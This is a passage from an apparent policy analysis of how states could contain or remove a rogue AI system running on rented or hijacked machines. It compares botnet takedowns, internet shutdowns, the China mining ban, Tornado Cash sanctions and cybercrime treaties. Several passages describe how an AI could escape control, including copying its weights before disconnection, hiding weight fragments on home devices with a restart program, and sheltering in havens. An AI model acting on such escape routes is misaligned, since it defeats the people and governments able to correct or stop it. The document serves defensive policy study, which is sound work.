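An enforcer can seize a system's domain name by ordering the company that registered it to redirect it, usually to a page with a police notice. This is quick, but the machine keeps running and a new name costs about $10. Seizing the name also doesn't stop a system that only makes outgoing connections. The digital mind in the libel case posts on a social network and may have no domain name.

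A government can also order internet providers on its territory to block an IP address. Visitors in other countries can still reach it, and visitors at home can get around the block through a relay such as a virtual private network. Blocking can also cut off unrelated websites, because many sites may share one address. In August 2022, Austrian providers carried out a copyright order by blocking 11 addresses belonging to Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for millions of sites. Thousands of unrelated websites became unreachable in Austria.

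The network that serves the machine can discard every packet going to or from its address, which engineers call *null-routing*. According to The Hacker News' *Global DDoS Attacks* (2026), the network operator Lumen null-routed servers that controlled several large botnets. A digital mind on a rented server might not last long after that, because it could no longer pay its rent.

An AI system might copy itself to another machine before an operator disconnects it. Sending 500 GB of weights over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 67 minutes, so an operator who cut the connection within an hour of the transfer starting could trap a system whose weights existed nowhere else. If the weights are already public, the system only has to send its instructions, memories and private key, which could take seconds, and download the model at the other end.

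A government can disconnect a whole region by ordering every provider there to withdraw its routes. Egypt's government did this in January 2011, and almost all Egyptian networks disappeared from the internet for five days. The shutdown was fairly easy because a handful of companies carried nearly all the country's traffic.

### What police already do to botnets

Police operations against botnets are the closest existing practice to taking down a distributed AI system. In these operations, police forces regularly act over the network against programs on thousands of computers owned by strangers.

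In the United States, these operations often depend on a change to the rules for search warrants. Before the change, a federal magistrate judge could, with few exceptions, authorise searches only in the judge's own district, one of 94. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Digital Searches and Seizures*, investigators who did not know where a computer was could not tell which court to ask, and an investigation of many computers could need warrants from many courts.

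Since December 2016, Rule 41(b)(6) of the *Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure* has let judges authorise remote access to machines outside their district if activities related to the crime may have occurred within it. The rule applies if somebody has used technology to conceal the machine's location or, in hacking investigations, if the damaged computers are in five or more districts. Officers must make reasonable efforts to notify the owners.

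Opponents thought a procedural rule was the wrong place to settle this. In a U.S. Courts hearing transcript, one witness objected that the amendment would greatly expand the use of an invasive and potentially damaging technique without regulating it.

The FBI relied on the rule to delete PlugX, a program that hackers paid by the Chinese government used to spy on thousands of computers. French police and the security company Sekoia.io had found a way to make the program delete itself. The FBI tested the deletion command to check that it would not harm the computers or collect their contents. Between August 2024 and January 2025, it used nine warrants from a single district in Pennsylvania to delete PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks, according to the Justice Department. It informed the owners through their internet providers.

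Police can also isolate a device without permanently deleting its software. When Russian military hackers took over a network of office and home routers, the Justice Department deleted the malicious files and changed the routers' firewall settings to keep the hackers out. The owners could reverse the firewall changes once they had secured their routers.

Sality, which had infected computers since 2003, is a better comparison for a distributed AI system because its copies passed commands directly to one another, without a central server. At the end of August 2026, the security company CrowdStrike and several governments ran a *sinkhole* operation, which diverted infected computers to machines the investigators controlled. The Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* adds that authorities in the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against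 Sality's domain names. Internet providers are helping to notify the owners of infected computers. The Department did not say how many computers were infected, and it is too early to know whether Sality will return.

Most operations target the servers that control infected machines and leave the machines themselves alone. In March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against four botnets that had hijacked more than three million devices, mainly routers, cameras and video recorders. The Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) describes seizures of domain names and virtual servers but no cleaning of the devices. The devices were therefore still vulnerable, and Krebs on Security's *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (2026) reports that imitators were already competing for them.

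StealC, a program that steals passwords, came back within months. In June 2026, police and companies acted against 326 servers and 142 domain names used by StealC and a related program (Help Net Security, *Law enforcement hits StealC and Amadey malware networks*, 2026). Less than five months later, they had to take down another 102 StealC servers (Help Net Security, *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins*, 2026). In the meantime, StealC's operators had partly moved to a "bulletproof" host, a company that ignores complaints about its customers. Police took that host down in late October (Network Security Magazine, *Operation Endgame Takes Down Gootloader, CastleRAT and StealC Servers*).

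These operations show that police can reach many machines, but not quickly. The PlugX deletions took about five months, whereas enforcers in the earlier takedown calculation had an average of ten days to stop each copy. Human criminals rented new servers to bring StealC back, and an AI system able to rent its own could presumably return faster.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The FBI could delete PlugX because the program had a deletion command that worked no matter who sent it. An AI system may not have such a command. Most botnet programs also sit idle when their instructions stop arriving, whereas a complete copy of an AI system can make its own plans. Even the sinkhole used against Sality depended on the copies communicating with one another, which copies of an AI system may not need to do.

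Deleting malware is also easier to justify than deleting a digital mind. Nobody wants PlugX on their computer, so police can delete it wherever they find it. A digital mind's host is a paid supplier, not a victim who wants it removed, and lawful customers may be using the same model.

The warrant rule fits this situation badly. A customer who pays for a server has not damaged it, so the provision on damaged computers does not apply. The provision on hidden machines might apply if the digital mind concealed its location, but it refers to searching, seizing and copying data. Prosecutors would have to persuade a judge that this includes stopping a paying customer's program. A warrant also requires a suspected crime, so the victim in the libel case, who has only a civil claim, could not get one. If the machine were abroad, there would also be the question of the other state's consent.

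The NetNut case of July 2026 falls between a botnet and lawful hosting. *The FBI and Google just took down a botnet* (Jacobs) describes NetNut as a commercial service that sent its customers' traffic through more than two million smart televisions and other home devices. The journalist Brian Krebs linked it to Alarum Technologies, a Nasdaq-listed company that had called its platform a consensual way to share bandwidth. Independent reviewers found that the devices' owners had not received clear notice. The FBI seized hundreds of domain names, and Google disabled accounts that controlled the network.

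Investigators would have had a much weaker case for treating NetNut as a botnet if the owners had knowingly agreed, even though criminals were using it. Node operators on a network such as Akash do agree to rent out their machines. An operation against a botnet would therefore be much better suited to stopping an AI system that had broken into other people's computers, or was using them as relays, than one that rented its computers.

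### Could a government turn off the whole internet?

If an AI system had spread too widely for these measures to work, a government might consider cutting everyone off from the internet. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, examines whether the United States could shut down the global internet at short notice. It assumes that an AI system has spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat.

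One way to cut off an AI system would be to shut down the internet worldwide, as Egypt did within its own borders. The largest networks, known as Tier 1 providers, could withdraw all their routes at once, which would make nearly the entire internet unreachable. But the US government would need to control most of these companies at the same time, and most are probably based abroad. Other networks would also detect the sudden change, and their software might automatically reverse it.

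Vermeer thinks the domain name system, the directory that translates domain names into IP addresses, may be an easier target. Twelve organisations operate the 13 root servers at the top of this directory. Nine of the organisations are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. However, the root servers run on nearly 2,000 machines worldwide, and other servers store recent answers, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. An AI system could also avoid the problem by keeping a list of IP addresses. People find those numbers hard to remember and rely on domain names instead, so disabling the directory might hinder the people fighting the AI system more than the AI system itself.

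Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder to evade but would take far more work. Networks connect their equipment and swap traffic in buildings called *internet exchange points*. The Internet Society counts more than 1,500 of them. Undersea cables, of which more than 600 are active or planned, carry over 99% of traffic between continents. Traffic is concentrated enough that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most of it. The rest could travel over satellites and private links between companies. Vermeer considers a complete physical disconnection impossible in any useful time.

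Even a successful shutdown would only contain the system. People would still have to organise a search for the copies and delete them, all without the internet. Vermeer also considers detonating nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, but finds this hugely destructive. Another option, releasing specialised AI programs to starve the system of computing power or hunt it down, is speculative in Vermeer's view. Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective, that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that preventing a crisis matters most.

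Vermeer's argument is persuasive for the adversary it assumes, which is clever enough to build its own routes across a broken internet. Losing the network would disrupt a weaker system more, and how much would depend on its form. A model split over machines in several cities would stop immediately, and so would a harness that sends its requests to a distant company's model. A complete copy in one building would keep running, but it could not earn money, rent machines or attack anything outside that building's network.

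### What a shutdown costs

Vermeer expects massive economic harm but gives no figure. Economists have estimated the cost of smaller shutdowns. The OECD estimated that Egypt's five days offline cost at least $90 million. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, counted 81 shutdowns in 19 countries in the year to June 2016 and estimated their total cost at $2.4 billion.

A richer and more connected country would lose more. In 2016, the consulting firm Deloitte estimated the loss for a highly connected country at $23.6 million a day for every 10 million inhabitants. For the United States, with about 340 million people, this comes to roughly $800 million a day, eight times the damage threshold for a covered incident under the AI Kill Switch Act. The figure is probably much higher today, since far more payments, phone calls and office work depend on the internet. These estimates don't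 include deaths that occur because people cannot call an ambulance.

By a simple test, a shutdown is justified if the damage it would prevent, multiplied by its chance of working, exceeds its cost. Three days offline would cost the United States at least $2.4 billion, based on Deloitte's figures. If the shutdown had a one-in-ten chance of stopping the system, it would make sense only against a system that would otherwise do more than $24 billion of damage. A botnet of the kind Amodei warned about, capable of hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, would exceed that threshold, while the attack on Hugging Face would fall far below it.

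### The "Robot Insurgency" exercise

Officials would have to make this judgement with very poor information. RAND rehearsed such a crisis four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, and *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Fifty people took part in all, 17 of them current or former American officials and the rest researchers. Participants in each two-hour session played the president's senior national security advisers.

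The exercise opened with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

The players' choices depended mainly on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for a confrontation over Taiwan, but if they blamed a rogue AI system, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. Because a government could hardly do both, the players looked for steps that would be right in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

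Players also doubted the government could carry out a targeted shutdown. They did not know which systems were most at risk, how to disconnect them or how to coordinate with the companies that had built them. Many thought current capabilities would be inadequate, and that responding effectively to a rogue AI system might be nearly impossible once it had spread so widely. They asked for faster analysis of AI systems, sturdier infrastructure and a detailed plan prepared in advance. In two sessions, players worried that putting shutdown switches in many products would create security and civil-rights risks.

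The pessimism about a rogue AI system comes partly from the exercise's premise that the agents had already spread around the world. The finding about attribution is more useful because it doesn't depend on that premise. A government that is unsure who is attacking may delay cutting any connection, or cut the wrong one.

### Matching the measure to the offence

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes deciding in advance how far a government should go, using three classes of response. Class 0 affects no more than one data centre. Class 1 restricts important infrastructure, for example by shutting down cloud regions or dividing up networks. Class 2 shuts down power and production on a large scale, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

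Gruetzemacher also distinguishes accidents from deliberate resistance by an AI system. For accidents, such as many agents driving one another into a runaway loop, the scheme relies on *circuit-breakers*, which cut connections automatically when activity passes a set limit and are easy to reset, like trading halts on stock exchanges. If the system is resisting, officials escalate step by step, getting approval from higher authorities each time, and keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

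An AI system could restart if the restrictions are lifted too soon. Gruetzemacher describes a system that hides pieces of its weights on home devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the model when restrictions end. A network cut may therefore have to last much longer than the attack, but at a cost of $800 million a day, a government would be under great pressure to end it early.

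Few incidents may call for anything between Class 0 and a very broad response. Gruetzemacher points out that a system that has spread beyond one data centre is unlikely to be in only two or three. The scheme also addresses only catastrophes, so it has no place for a fraud or a libel. Extended downwards to ordinary offences, a scale might look like this:

| Measure | Who else it affects | Offence that could justify it |
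|---|---|---|
| Seize a domain name | Usually nobody | A proven civil wrong committed through that site |
| Drop traffic to one address | Anyone who shares the address | A proven civil wrong if nobody shares it, otherwise a serious crime |
| Delete a program remotely | The machine's owner, if the deletion goes wrong | A serious crime, with a warrant and notice to the owner |
| Isolate a data centre or cloud region | Possibly thousands of lawful customers | A continuing attack that endangers lives or essential services |
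| Disconnect a country | Its whole population | An imminent threat of mass deaths, if the system depends on the connection |
| Shut down the global internet | Billions of people | A threat to humanity's survival, and only if the shutdown had a realistic chance of working |

The victim in the libel case could justify only the two mildest measures, and seizing a domain name would not help. Dropping traffic to the digital mind's address would silence it until it rented another machine, but the victim would first have to persuade a court to issue an injunction against a network operator that had done nothing wrong. The operator could dispute the injunction on the same ground that a cloud company could.

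## What happened when states tried to suppress other distributed systems?

No government has yet had to shut down an AI system that runs on strangers' machines, but governments have tried to suppress other distributed systems. China banned bitcoin mining in 2021, the United States imposed sanctions on the privacy tool Tornado Cash in 2022, and courts have been closing file-sharing services since 2001. Whether these efforts worked depends on the state's goal. A large drop in an activity is enough if the goal was to reduce it, but not if the goal was to eliminate it, because even a small remnant can grow back.

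### China's ban on bitcoin mining

Computers around the world keep Bitcoin's accounts in place of a bank, and their owners can earn new coins in return. In a process called *mining*, the computers compete to add the next batch of payments to the public record by guessing numbers until one satisfies a mathematical rule. The *hashrate* is the number of guesses per second, measured in exahashes per second (EH/s). An exahash is a billion billion guesses. Anyone with a suitable machine can join, so China's ban on mining was in effect a ban on one kind of permissionless network.

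China's central government called for a crackdown on bitcoin mining in May 2021, and provinces carried it out largely by cutting off miners' electricity. Sichuan told power companies to stop supplying miners by 20 June and ordered officials to search for hidden mines, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Bitcoin dives as China widens crackdown on crypto mining* (2021). The order named 26 mines, all registered with the government. The Block's *Sichuan orders state power grid to cut supply for 26 bitcoin mining farms* predicted that the order would work less well against smaller mines that bought power privately from small plants, so the miners who had cooperated with officials were the easiest to shut down.

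Researchers at the University of Cambridge tracked the results. The first two figures below come from Rauchs (2021), *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*, and the next three from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). The last two are estimates by Luxor, a mining-services company, in Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) and Philpot's 2026 update of the same title.

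| Date | China's share of world bitcoin mining |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% |
| April 2021 | 46% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22.3% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% |
| Late 2025 | 14.1% |
| Mid-2026 | 12.2% |

The zero is misleading because the Cambridge figures rely on mining pools, groups of miners who share their rewards, to report where their members connect from. A miner who connected through a virtual private network appeared to be in another country. Germany and Ireland each had more than 4% of reported mining in August 2021, although the researchers knew of no significant mining in either. Reported mining in China then rose from nothing to 30 EH/s in one month, too fast for anyone to have found or built that many hidden sites. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thinks it more likely that many miners had never stopped and became less careful about hiding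 their location over time.

The network's total computing power is a better guide, because anyone can estimate it from the public record without knowing where the machines are. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that it fell by 38% in June 2021. If China still had 46% of the network when the ban took effect, and nothing changed elsewhere, about five-sixths of Chinese mining stopped (38 / 46 ≈ 0.83) and the rest continued.

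Worldwide, the effect was brief. Total computing power fell to a low of 57 EH/s on 27 June 2021, had almost returned to its earlier level by late December, at 194 EH/s, and set a record of 248 EH/s in February 2022. Between April and August, the American share rose from 16.8% to 35.4%, Kazakhstan's from 8.2% to 18.1% and Russia's from 6.8% to 11%. Other countries' shares rise automatically when China's falls, but American mining also grew in absolute terms, from 26 EH/s in June to 43 EH/s in August. Chinese miners were used to moving, as many had taken their machines from Xinjiang to Sichuan each year for the cheap hydropower of the rainy season, and back when it ended.

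Bitcoin's rules also encouraged the recovery. The network issues new coins at a nearly constant rate regardless of how many machines are mining, so when 38% of the computing power disappears, each remaining machine soon earns about 1.6 times as many coins (1 / 0.62). A ban in one country therefore makes mining more profitable everywhere else.

Kazakhstan did not remain a refuge for displaced miners. After power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown, it raised taxes on miners and pursued unregistered ones. It had 13.2% of world mining by January 2022 but has since dropped out of the top ten. A country that welcomes displaced machines may change its policy if they strain its electricity supply.

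Five years on, China is still the world's third-largest mining country. Its estimated 115 EH/s is twice the world total at the low point of June 2021, although much of that growth comes from faster machines. Philpot attributes the network's recent shrinkage to economics rather than policy. The price of bitcoin fell by about half from its October 2025 high, and total computing power is about 12% below its December peak because older machines no longer earn enough to cover their electricity. Luxor sells services to miners and has an interest in describing the network as resilient, but the fall in computing power is easy to verify.

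China's ban on bitcoin mining was a substantial success at reducing mining within the country, but its effect on mining worldwide had largely worn off within six months.

### Sanctions against Tornado Cash

Payments on a public blockchain such as Ethereum are visible to everyone. Tornado Cash hides the link between sender and recipient. A user pays a fixed amount, such as 1 ETH (Ethereum's currency), into a pool with other people's deposits. The user later proves that they made one of the deposits, without revealing which, and withdraws the same amount to a new address. If 1,000 people have deposits in the pool, an observer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing whose withdrawal it is.

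The tool consists of *smart contracts*, programs stored on the blockchain that run whenever somebody calls them. In 2020 the developers gave up the ability to alter the main contracts, so a court could not order them to switch the contracts off. Only a change to Ethereum itself could have switched them off. Hu and Fangting point out that Ethereum's users made such a change in 2016 to deal with a contract called The DAO, but only after a bitter dispute, which ended with the network splitting in two.

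On 8 August 2022, the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, alleging that people had laundered more than $7 billion through it since 2019. Americans could no longer lawfully use it.

The contracts kept working, but most users left. Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found 72% fewer weekly transactions after the sanctions than before. Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, found falls of more than 90% within a month on the three blockchains they studied. The different starting points probably explain much of the gap. The first figure compares long-run averages, which include the tool's quiet early months, while the second seems to start from a busier period.

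The two papers disagree about how much money stayed in the pools. This matters because a fuller pool hides its users better. Brownworth and colleagues found that balances recovered during 2023, and that all but the largest pool held more on average than before the sanctions. Cristodaro and colleagues found that the Ethereum pools lost more than two-thirds of their value within 18 months. The largest pool, which held most of the money, did shrink, but this does not fully explain the difference. If Brownworth and colleagues are right, a patient criminal could still hide fairly well even though few people were using the tool.

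Some of the remaining users moved large sums. In the first eight weeks, 487 addresses deposited about $62.6 million, an average of nearly $130,000 each, according to *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022). The people with the most to hide may have been among the least likely to leave. If so, the sanctions reduced laundering by less than they reduced use.

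The sanctions took effect through the companies that connected users to the code. The main websites disappeared, some exchanges refused coins that had passed through the tool, and popular wallet programs blocked it or displayed warnings. Anyone who knew how to send commands directly to the contracts could still use them, but most people did not. Each user who left also made the tool less private for those who stayed, which encouraged more of them to leave.

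Use fell almost as far on the two blockchains with weaker American connections. Cristodaro and colleagues suggest that the major wallets used the same compliance software for all three. One country's law can therefore affect a system worldwide if people everywhere reach it through the same few products.

Two things make the cause and extent of the decline less certain. Dutch police arrested one of the developers, Alexey Pertsev, two days after the Treasury's announcement, so weekly figures cannot separate fear of sanctions from fear of prosecution. Neither paper had data that could track users who switched to other ways of hiding money. A rival service on another blockchain grew only slightly that August, but users had many other options.

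The companies that process Ethereum transactions were a weaker chokepoint. Specialists called *block builders* choose which transactions go into each new batch, or block. After a federal district court upheld the sanctions in August 2023, builders responsible for 89% of blocks stopped including Tornado Cash transactions. One company, Titan Builder, then handled nearly all of them, although it produced only 10.6% of blocks. Brownworth and colleagues reasonably see this dependence on one company as a sign of fragility, but it also shows how little a partial boycott achieves. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so a user whose transaction only Titan would accept had to wait about two minutes on average (12 / 0.106 ≈ 113 seconds).

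Some companies refused to cooperate even though blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions paid lower fees than other blocks. The paper attributes their refusal to principle. An enforcer who needs every operator's cooperation has to expect a few to refuse even when they lose money by it.

### Can a government sanction code that nobody controls?

Six users of Tornado Cash challenged the sanctions in court. The Treasury had imposed them under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president block property in which a foreign person has an interest. The court had to decide whether an unchangeable smart contract is property.

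In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held that the Treasury could not sanction the unchangeable code of Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency tool, because the code is not property. Property has to be capable of being owned, and 600 Camp's *What is "property"?* (2024) explains that the judges thought nobody could own code that even its creators cannot change or remove. Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024) adds that nobody can exclude anyone else from using it. The Treasury's own regulations define property to include contracts and services, but the court decided that the code was neither. It accepted that North Korean hackers and other criminals had exploited Tornado Cash, and left it to Congress to update the law.

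The ruling is narrow, and Bloomberg Law's *'Smart Contracts' Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* warns that sanctions may still reach code that its developers can upgrade. An AI agent whose published weights anyone can copy, and whose instructions nobody can alter, might resemble the Tornado Cash contracts closely enough for the same argument to succeed. The argument would not protect the server the agent runs on, because somebody owns it, and a legislature could write a statute that did not depend on ownership. But a court that applied *Van Loon* to such an agent would be limiting the government's power because no human controlled the agent.

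The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025. Cristodaro and colleagues found no substantial rebound on any of the three blockchains by June. Three months is a short time, but the result suggests that a measure can keep suppressing a system after losing its legal basis. This helps enforcers, but it is worrying because a later victory in court may not restore what an unlawful measure destroyed.

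Governments also prosecuted the people who wrote the code. In May 2024, a Dutch court sentenced Pertsev to five years and four months in prison for money laundering. He appealed, and the authorities released him with an electronic tag in February 2025. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and violate sanctions. The following month, he asked the judge to overturn the conviction. American prosecutors had charged a third developer, Roman Semenov, in 2023, but he was still at large when Storm stood trial. These cases may discourage other programmers from releasing such tools, but they could not stop this one, because the defendants had no more power over the contracts than the court did.

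### File sharing

Napster, the first popular file-sharing service, kept a central index of which user had which song. American courts ordered it to keep copyrighted music off the service, and it shut down in July 2001. Its successors did not rely on a central index. BitTorrent, also released in 2001, lets users exchange pieces of a file directly, and since 2005 they have been able to find one another without a central server. BitTorrent still works because no court has been able to shut it down.

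Most people found files through websites such as The Pirate Bay, so copyright owners asked courts to order internet providers to block those sites. Blocking a site makes the files harder to find but leaves them on users' computers.

Legal services later removed much of the reason to copy music illegally. When Napster closed, people had few convenient legal ways to get music online, but streaming services such as Spotify now offer most popular songs for a monthly fee, or free with advertisements. Blocking and legal streaming spread at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much each changed people's habits.

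### Which chokepoints worked?

| Case | What worked | What survived | Effect on the activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining | Cutting off electricity | Hidden mines and machines sent abroad | Lower in China for years, but the world total recovered in about six months |
| Tornado Cash | Pressure on websites, exchanges and wallets | The contracts and a few willing operators | Much lower for nearly three years, with an unknown amount moving elsewhere |
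| File sharing | Closing a service that kept a central index | Software with no central server | Moved to software without an index, and lost some of its appeal once lawful services spread |

In each case, enforcers did best against companies with something to lose and worst against the core of the system, whether that was the bitcoin network, the Tornado Cash contracts or the BitTorrent software. Police have had similar results with botnets, which criminals rebuild on new servers.

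When states tried to suppress mining, it moved, because its profits did not depend on where the machines were and each miner gained when others left. Use of Tornado Cash shrank instead, because each user needed the others. An AI agent that works alone is more like a miner, since it does not need other agents like it and could probably charge more for its work if enforcers removed its competitors. The steep fall in the use of Tornado Cash is therefore too optimistic a guide to how enforcement would affect AI.

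Control over chips gives enforcers an advantage against AI systems that they lacked against cryptocurrency miners. In 2021, Chinese miners could ship their machines abroad and sell or restart them almost anywhere. An AI system on a rented server has to leave the hardware behind and find another machine with enough memory, in a market that export controls already restrict. The advantage is smaller against models that fit on a home computer.

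An AI agent also needs a steadier income. Bitcoin pays miners automatically in whatever country they work, and the Tornado Cash contracts had no bills because users paid for each transaction. An agent on a rented server has to keep paying rent, so it usually has to find customers. It could become unable to pay if states put pressure on payment companies and marketplaces, or if a stablecoin issuer froze the agent's coins. The fall in mining since late 2025 suggests that reducing profits can shut down machines that a ban in one country would only relocate, although a halving of bitcoin's price shrank the network by only about an eighth.

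Cryptocurrency mining was in one respect much easier to police than AI computing would be. Mining machines do nothing else, so any site full of them was breaking the ban, and its electricity use helped the authorities find it. AI chips serve hospitals, banks and universities, and a server's power bill would not show that one of its customers was a fugitive AI system. China's ban is a good precedent for banning all AI computing above a certain size, but a poor one for removing a single system from an industry that stays lawful.

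An AI system could also adapt in ways that Tornado Cash could not. When the websites went offline, the contracts could not build new ones, open accounts at another exchange or persuade a company to process their transactions. People had to do these things, and most were afraid to. A capable agent could attempt all of them itself, without fear of prison. The agents in the Spore.fun experiment adapted badly when traders exploited them, but later systems are far more capable.

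### Reducing an activity or eliminating it

Hu and Fangting compare ownerless AI agents to feral animals. Wildlife authorities can at least try to exterminate an invasive species, but they think enforcers dealing with AI agents would have to settle for something more like quarantine, in which other services refuse to deal with the agents. Hu and Fangting also expect some agents to attract human defenders, as wild horses do.

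For most offences, quarantine would be enough. If enforcers cut the number of AI systems committing fraud by 90%, and each remaining system did no more harm than before, they would prevent 90% of the losses, which few laws against human fraud achieve.

However, the reduction would have to be continuous. If a single large operation cut the number of copies of a system from 1,000 to 100 and enforcement then returned to its previous level, the copies would number 1,000 again in about 46 days, assuming they doubled every 14 days as in the earlier calculation. The bitcoin network took six months to recover, partly because miners had to transport their machines. The sanctions on Tornado Cash had a longer effect than a raid would have had, because exchanges and wallets kept applying them to new transactions every day.

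Even a lasting reduction in the number of copies may not be enough if the system could cause a catastrophe. If each copy independently had a 1% chance per year of causing one, the chance that at least one of 100 copies would do so in a given year would be 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Cutting the number to ten would still leave a chance of nearly 10% every year.

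## What could a treaty add, and what would states give up?

Even if most governments cooperated to remove copies of an AI system, some copies might survive in a haven where foreign orders have no effect. Those copies could start new ones elsewhere, so the other governments would have to keep removing them indefinitely. A treaty might get the haven to cooperate, but every state that signed would have to give foreigners some influence over machines on its own territory.

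### How much difference does one haven make?

Suppose that 2,500 servers worldwide are large enough for the model and open to unidentified customers, and that a tenth of them are in a haven. These 250 servers hold 2,000 chips, as many as the haven in the earlier example. Nobody removes copies there, so the haven fills up and stays full, with one copy on each server. If each copy starts an average of 0.10 new copies a day, the haven's 250 copies start 25 a day, all in other countries because the haven has no room for more.

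Enforcers in the other countries remove 15% of running copies daily. Without the haven, the population there would halve every 14 days until none were left. With the haven, it settles at the number (R) where removals equal starts:

0.15R = 0.10R + 25, so R = 500

The total is 750 copies, compared with 2,500 without any enforcement. Enforcement against nine-tenths of the servers therefore removes 70% of the copies. Each server in the haven accounts for three copies, the one it runs and two abroad that are sustained by that copy's offspring.

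Enforcers could reduce the number of copies outside the haven without its help. If they doubled their removal rate to 30% a day, 125 copies would remain. If they kept it at 15% but customer checks cut the start rate to 0.04, about 90 would remain. But the number outside cannot reach zero while the haven is full. At the original rates, enforcers would have to remove 75 copies a day for as long as the haven lasts. At $500 each, that would cost $13.7 million a year. Enforcers would save money by paying the haven any smaller annual sum to cooperate.

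Partial participation therefore reduces the number of copies but imposes a permanent burden, and only full participation can eliminate the copies. The reduction would not help the victim in the libel case, since a single copy in the haven could go on publishing.

### Treaties for enforcing orders abroad

The main treaty on cybercrime is the Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001. It had 82 parties after Papua New Guinea joined in May, according to CADE's *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime* (2026). Each party must outlaw certain computer crimes, such as hacking, and let its police preserve data, demand it from companies and search computers. The police must also be able to delete the data they find or make it inaccessible, which comes close to a power to stop a program. One party can ask another to search and seize on its behalf,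 but the other may refuse if it considers the offence political, or if helping would harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests.

In 2014, the committee that oversees the Convention found that replies to such requests normally took between six and 24 months. A country that answered every request but took six months to remove each copy would have a removal rate of about 0.6% a day, against a start rate of 10%, so it would still be a haven in practice.

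The Council of Europe's 2022 *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* would speed up the search for evidence. Police could ask a foreign registrar who owns a domain name, or ask a foreign cloud company directly who its customer is. Governments would also help one another faster in emergencies, defined as situations that pose a significant and imminent risk to someone's life or safety. In return, they would have to protect the personal data they received, and a party could suspend transfers to a country that systematically failed to do so.

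A company that did not want to name its customer could still delay for 95 days. If it did not answer within 30 days, the police would have to go through the company's government, which would have 45 days to serve the order. The company would then have another 20 days to reply. In the earlier calculation of takedown rates, enforcers had only ten days. The Protocol also covers only requests for information, so nobody could use it to have a machine turned off. Fifty-two states have signed it, but it needs five ratifications to take effect, and Costa Rica's in April 2026 was the fourth.

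The UN Convention against Cybercrime, adopted in December 2024, would extend cooperation to countries outside the Budapest system, including China and Russia. Parties would have to help one another collect electronic evidence of any serious crime, defined as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. They could refuse a request that seemed intended to punish someone for their religion, ethnic origin or political opinions. Human-rights groups think this protection is too weak, because a government could make peaceful criticism a serious crime and then ask other countries for evidence.

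A Russian official quoted in Sputnik Việt Nam's *95 quốc gia đã ký Công ước LHQ về tội phạm mạng* (2026) put the number of signatories to the UN cybercrime convention at 95 in October. But the treaty needs 40 ratifications to take effect, and Vietnam's, in April, was only the third, according to Việt Nam News' *Việt Nam promotes global participation in UN Convention against Cybercrime* (2026). States can also join with exceptions, so a country can be a party to the treaty and remain a haven for certain offences. The Dutch Treaty Database shows that Qatar does not consider itself bound by three articles, which cover child sexual abuse material, grooming and the sharing of intimate images without consent. Azerbaijan has opted out of the clause that lets another party take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice.

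States that trust one another can move much faster. Under a 2021 EU regulation on terrorist content, an authority in any member state can order a hosting company in another to remove such material within one hour. Authorities in the company's country can review the order afterwards. A treaty that applied the same procedure to a named server rental would work well against AI systems. However, the EU's members share a supreme court and a charter of rights, and each has given up the chance to check a foreign order before a company on its territory obeys it.

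### A crime without a criminal

Both cybercrime conventions are based on the assumption that somebody has committed a crime. Their main offences require intent, and criminal law applies to people and, in many countries, to companies. Police can open an investigation without a suspect, so they could ask for foreign help against an AI system as long as a human might be behind it. The legal basis for seizing its server would weaken as they gathered evidence that the system had acted alone, and if they proved that no human had intended the harm, there might be no crime left to investigate.

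A legislature could solve this by making it a crime for a host to keep running a system after an official notice to stop. The offender would then be the host, whom existing law can punish. Other countries would probably need the same offence, because many states help only when the conduct is also a crime under their own law. To count as serious under the UN convention, the offence would need a maximum sentence of at least four years, which is a harsh penalty for failing to close an account.

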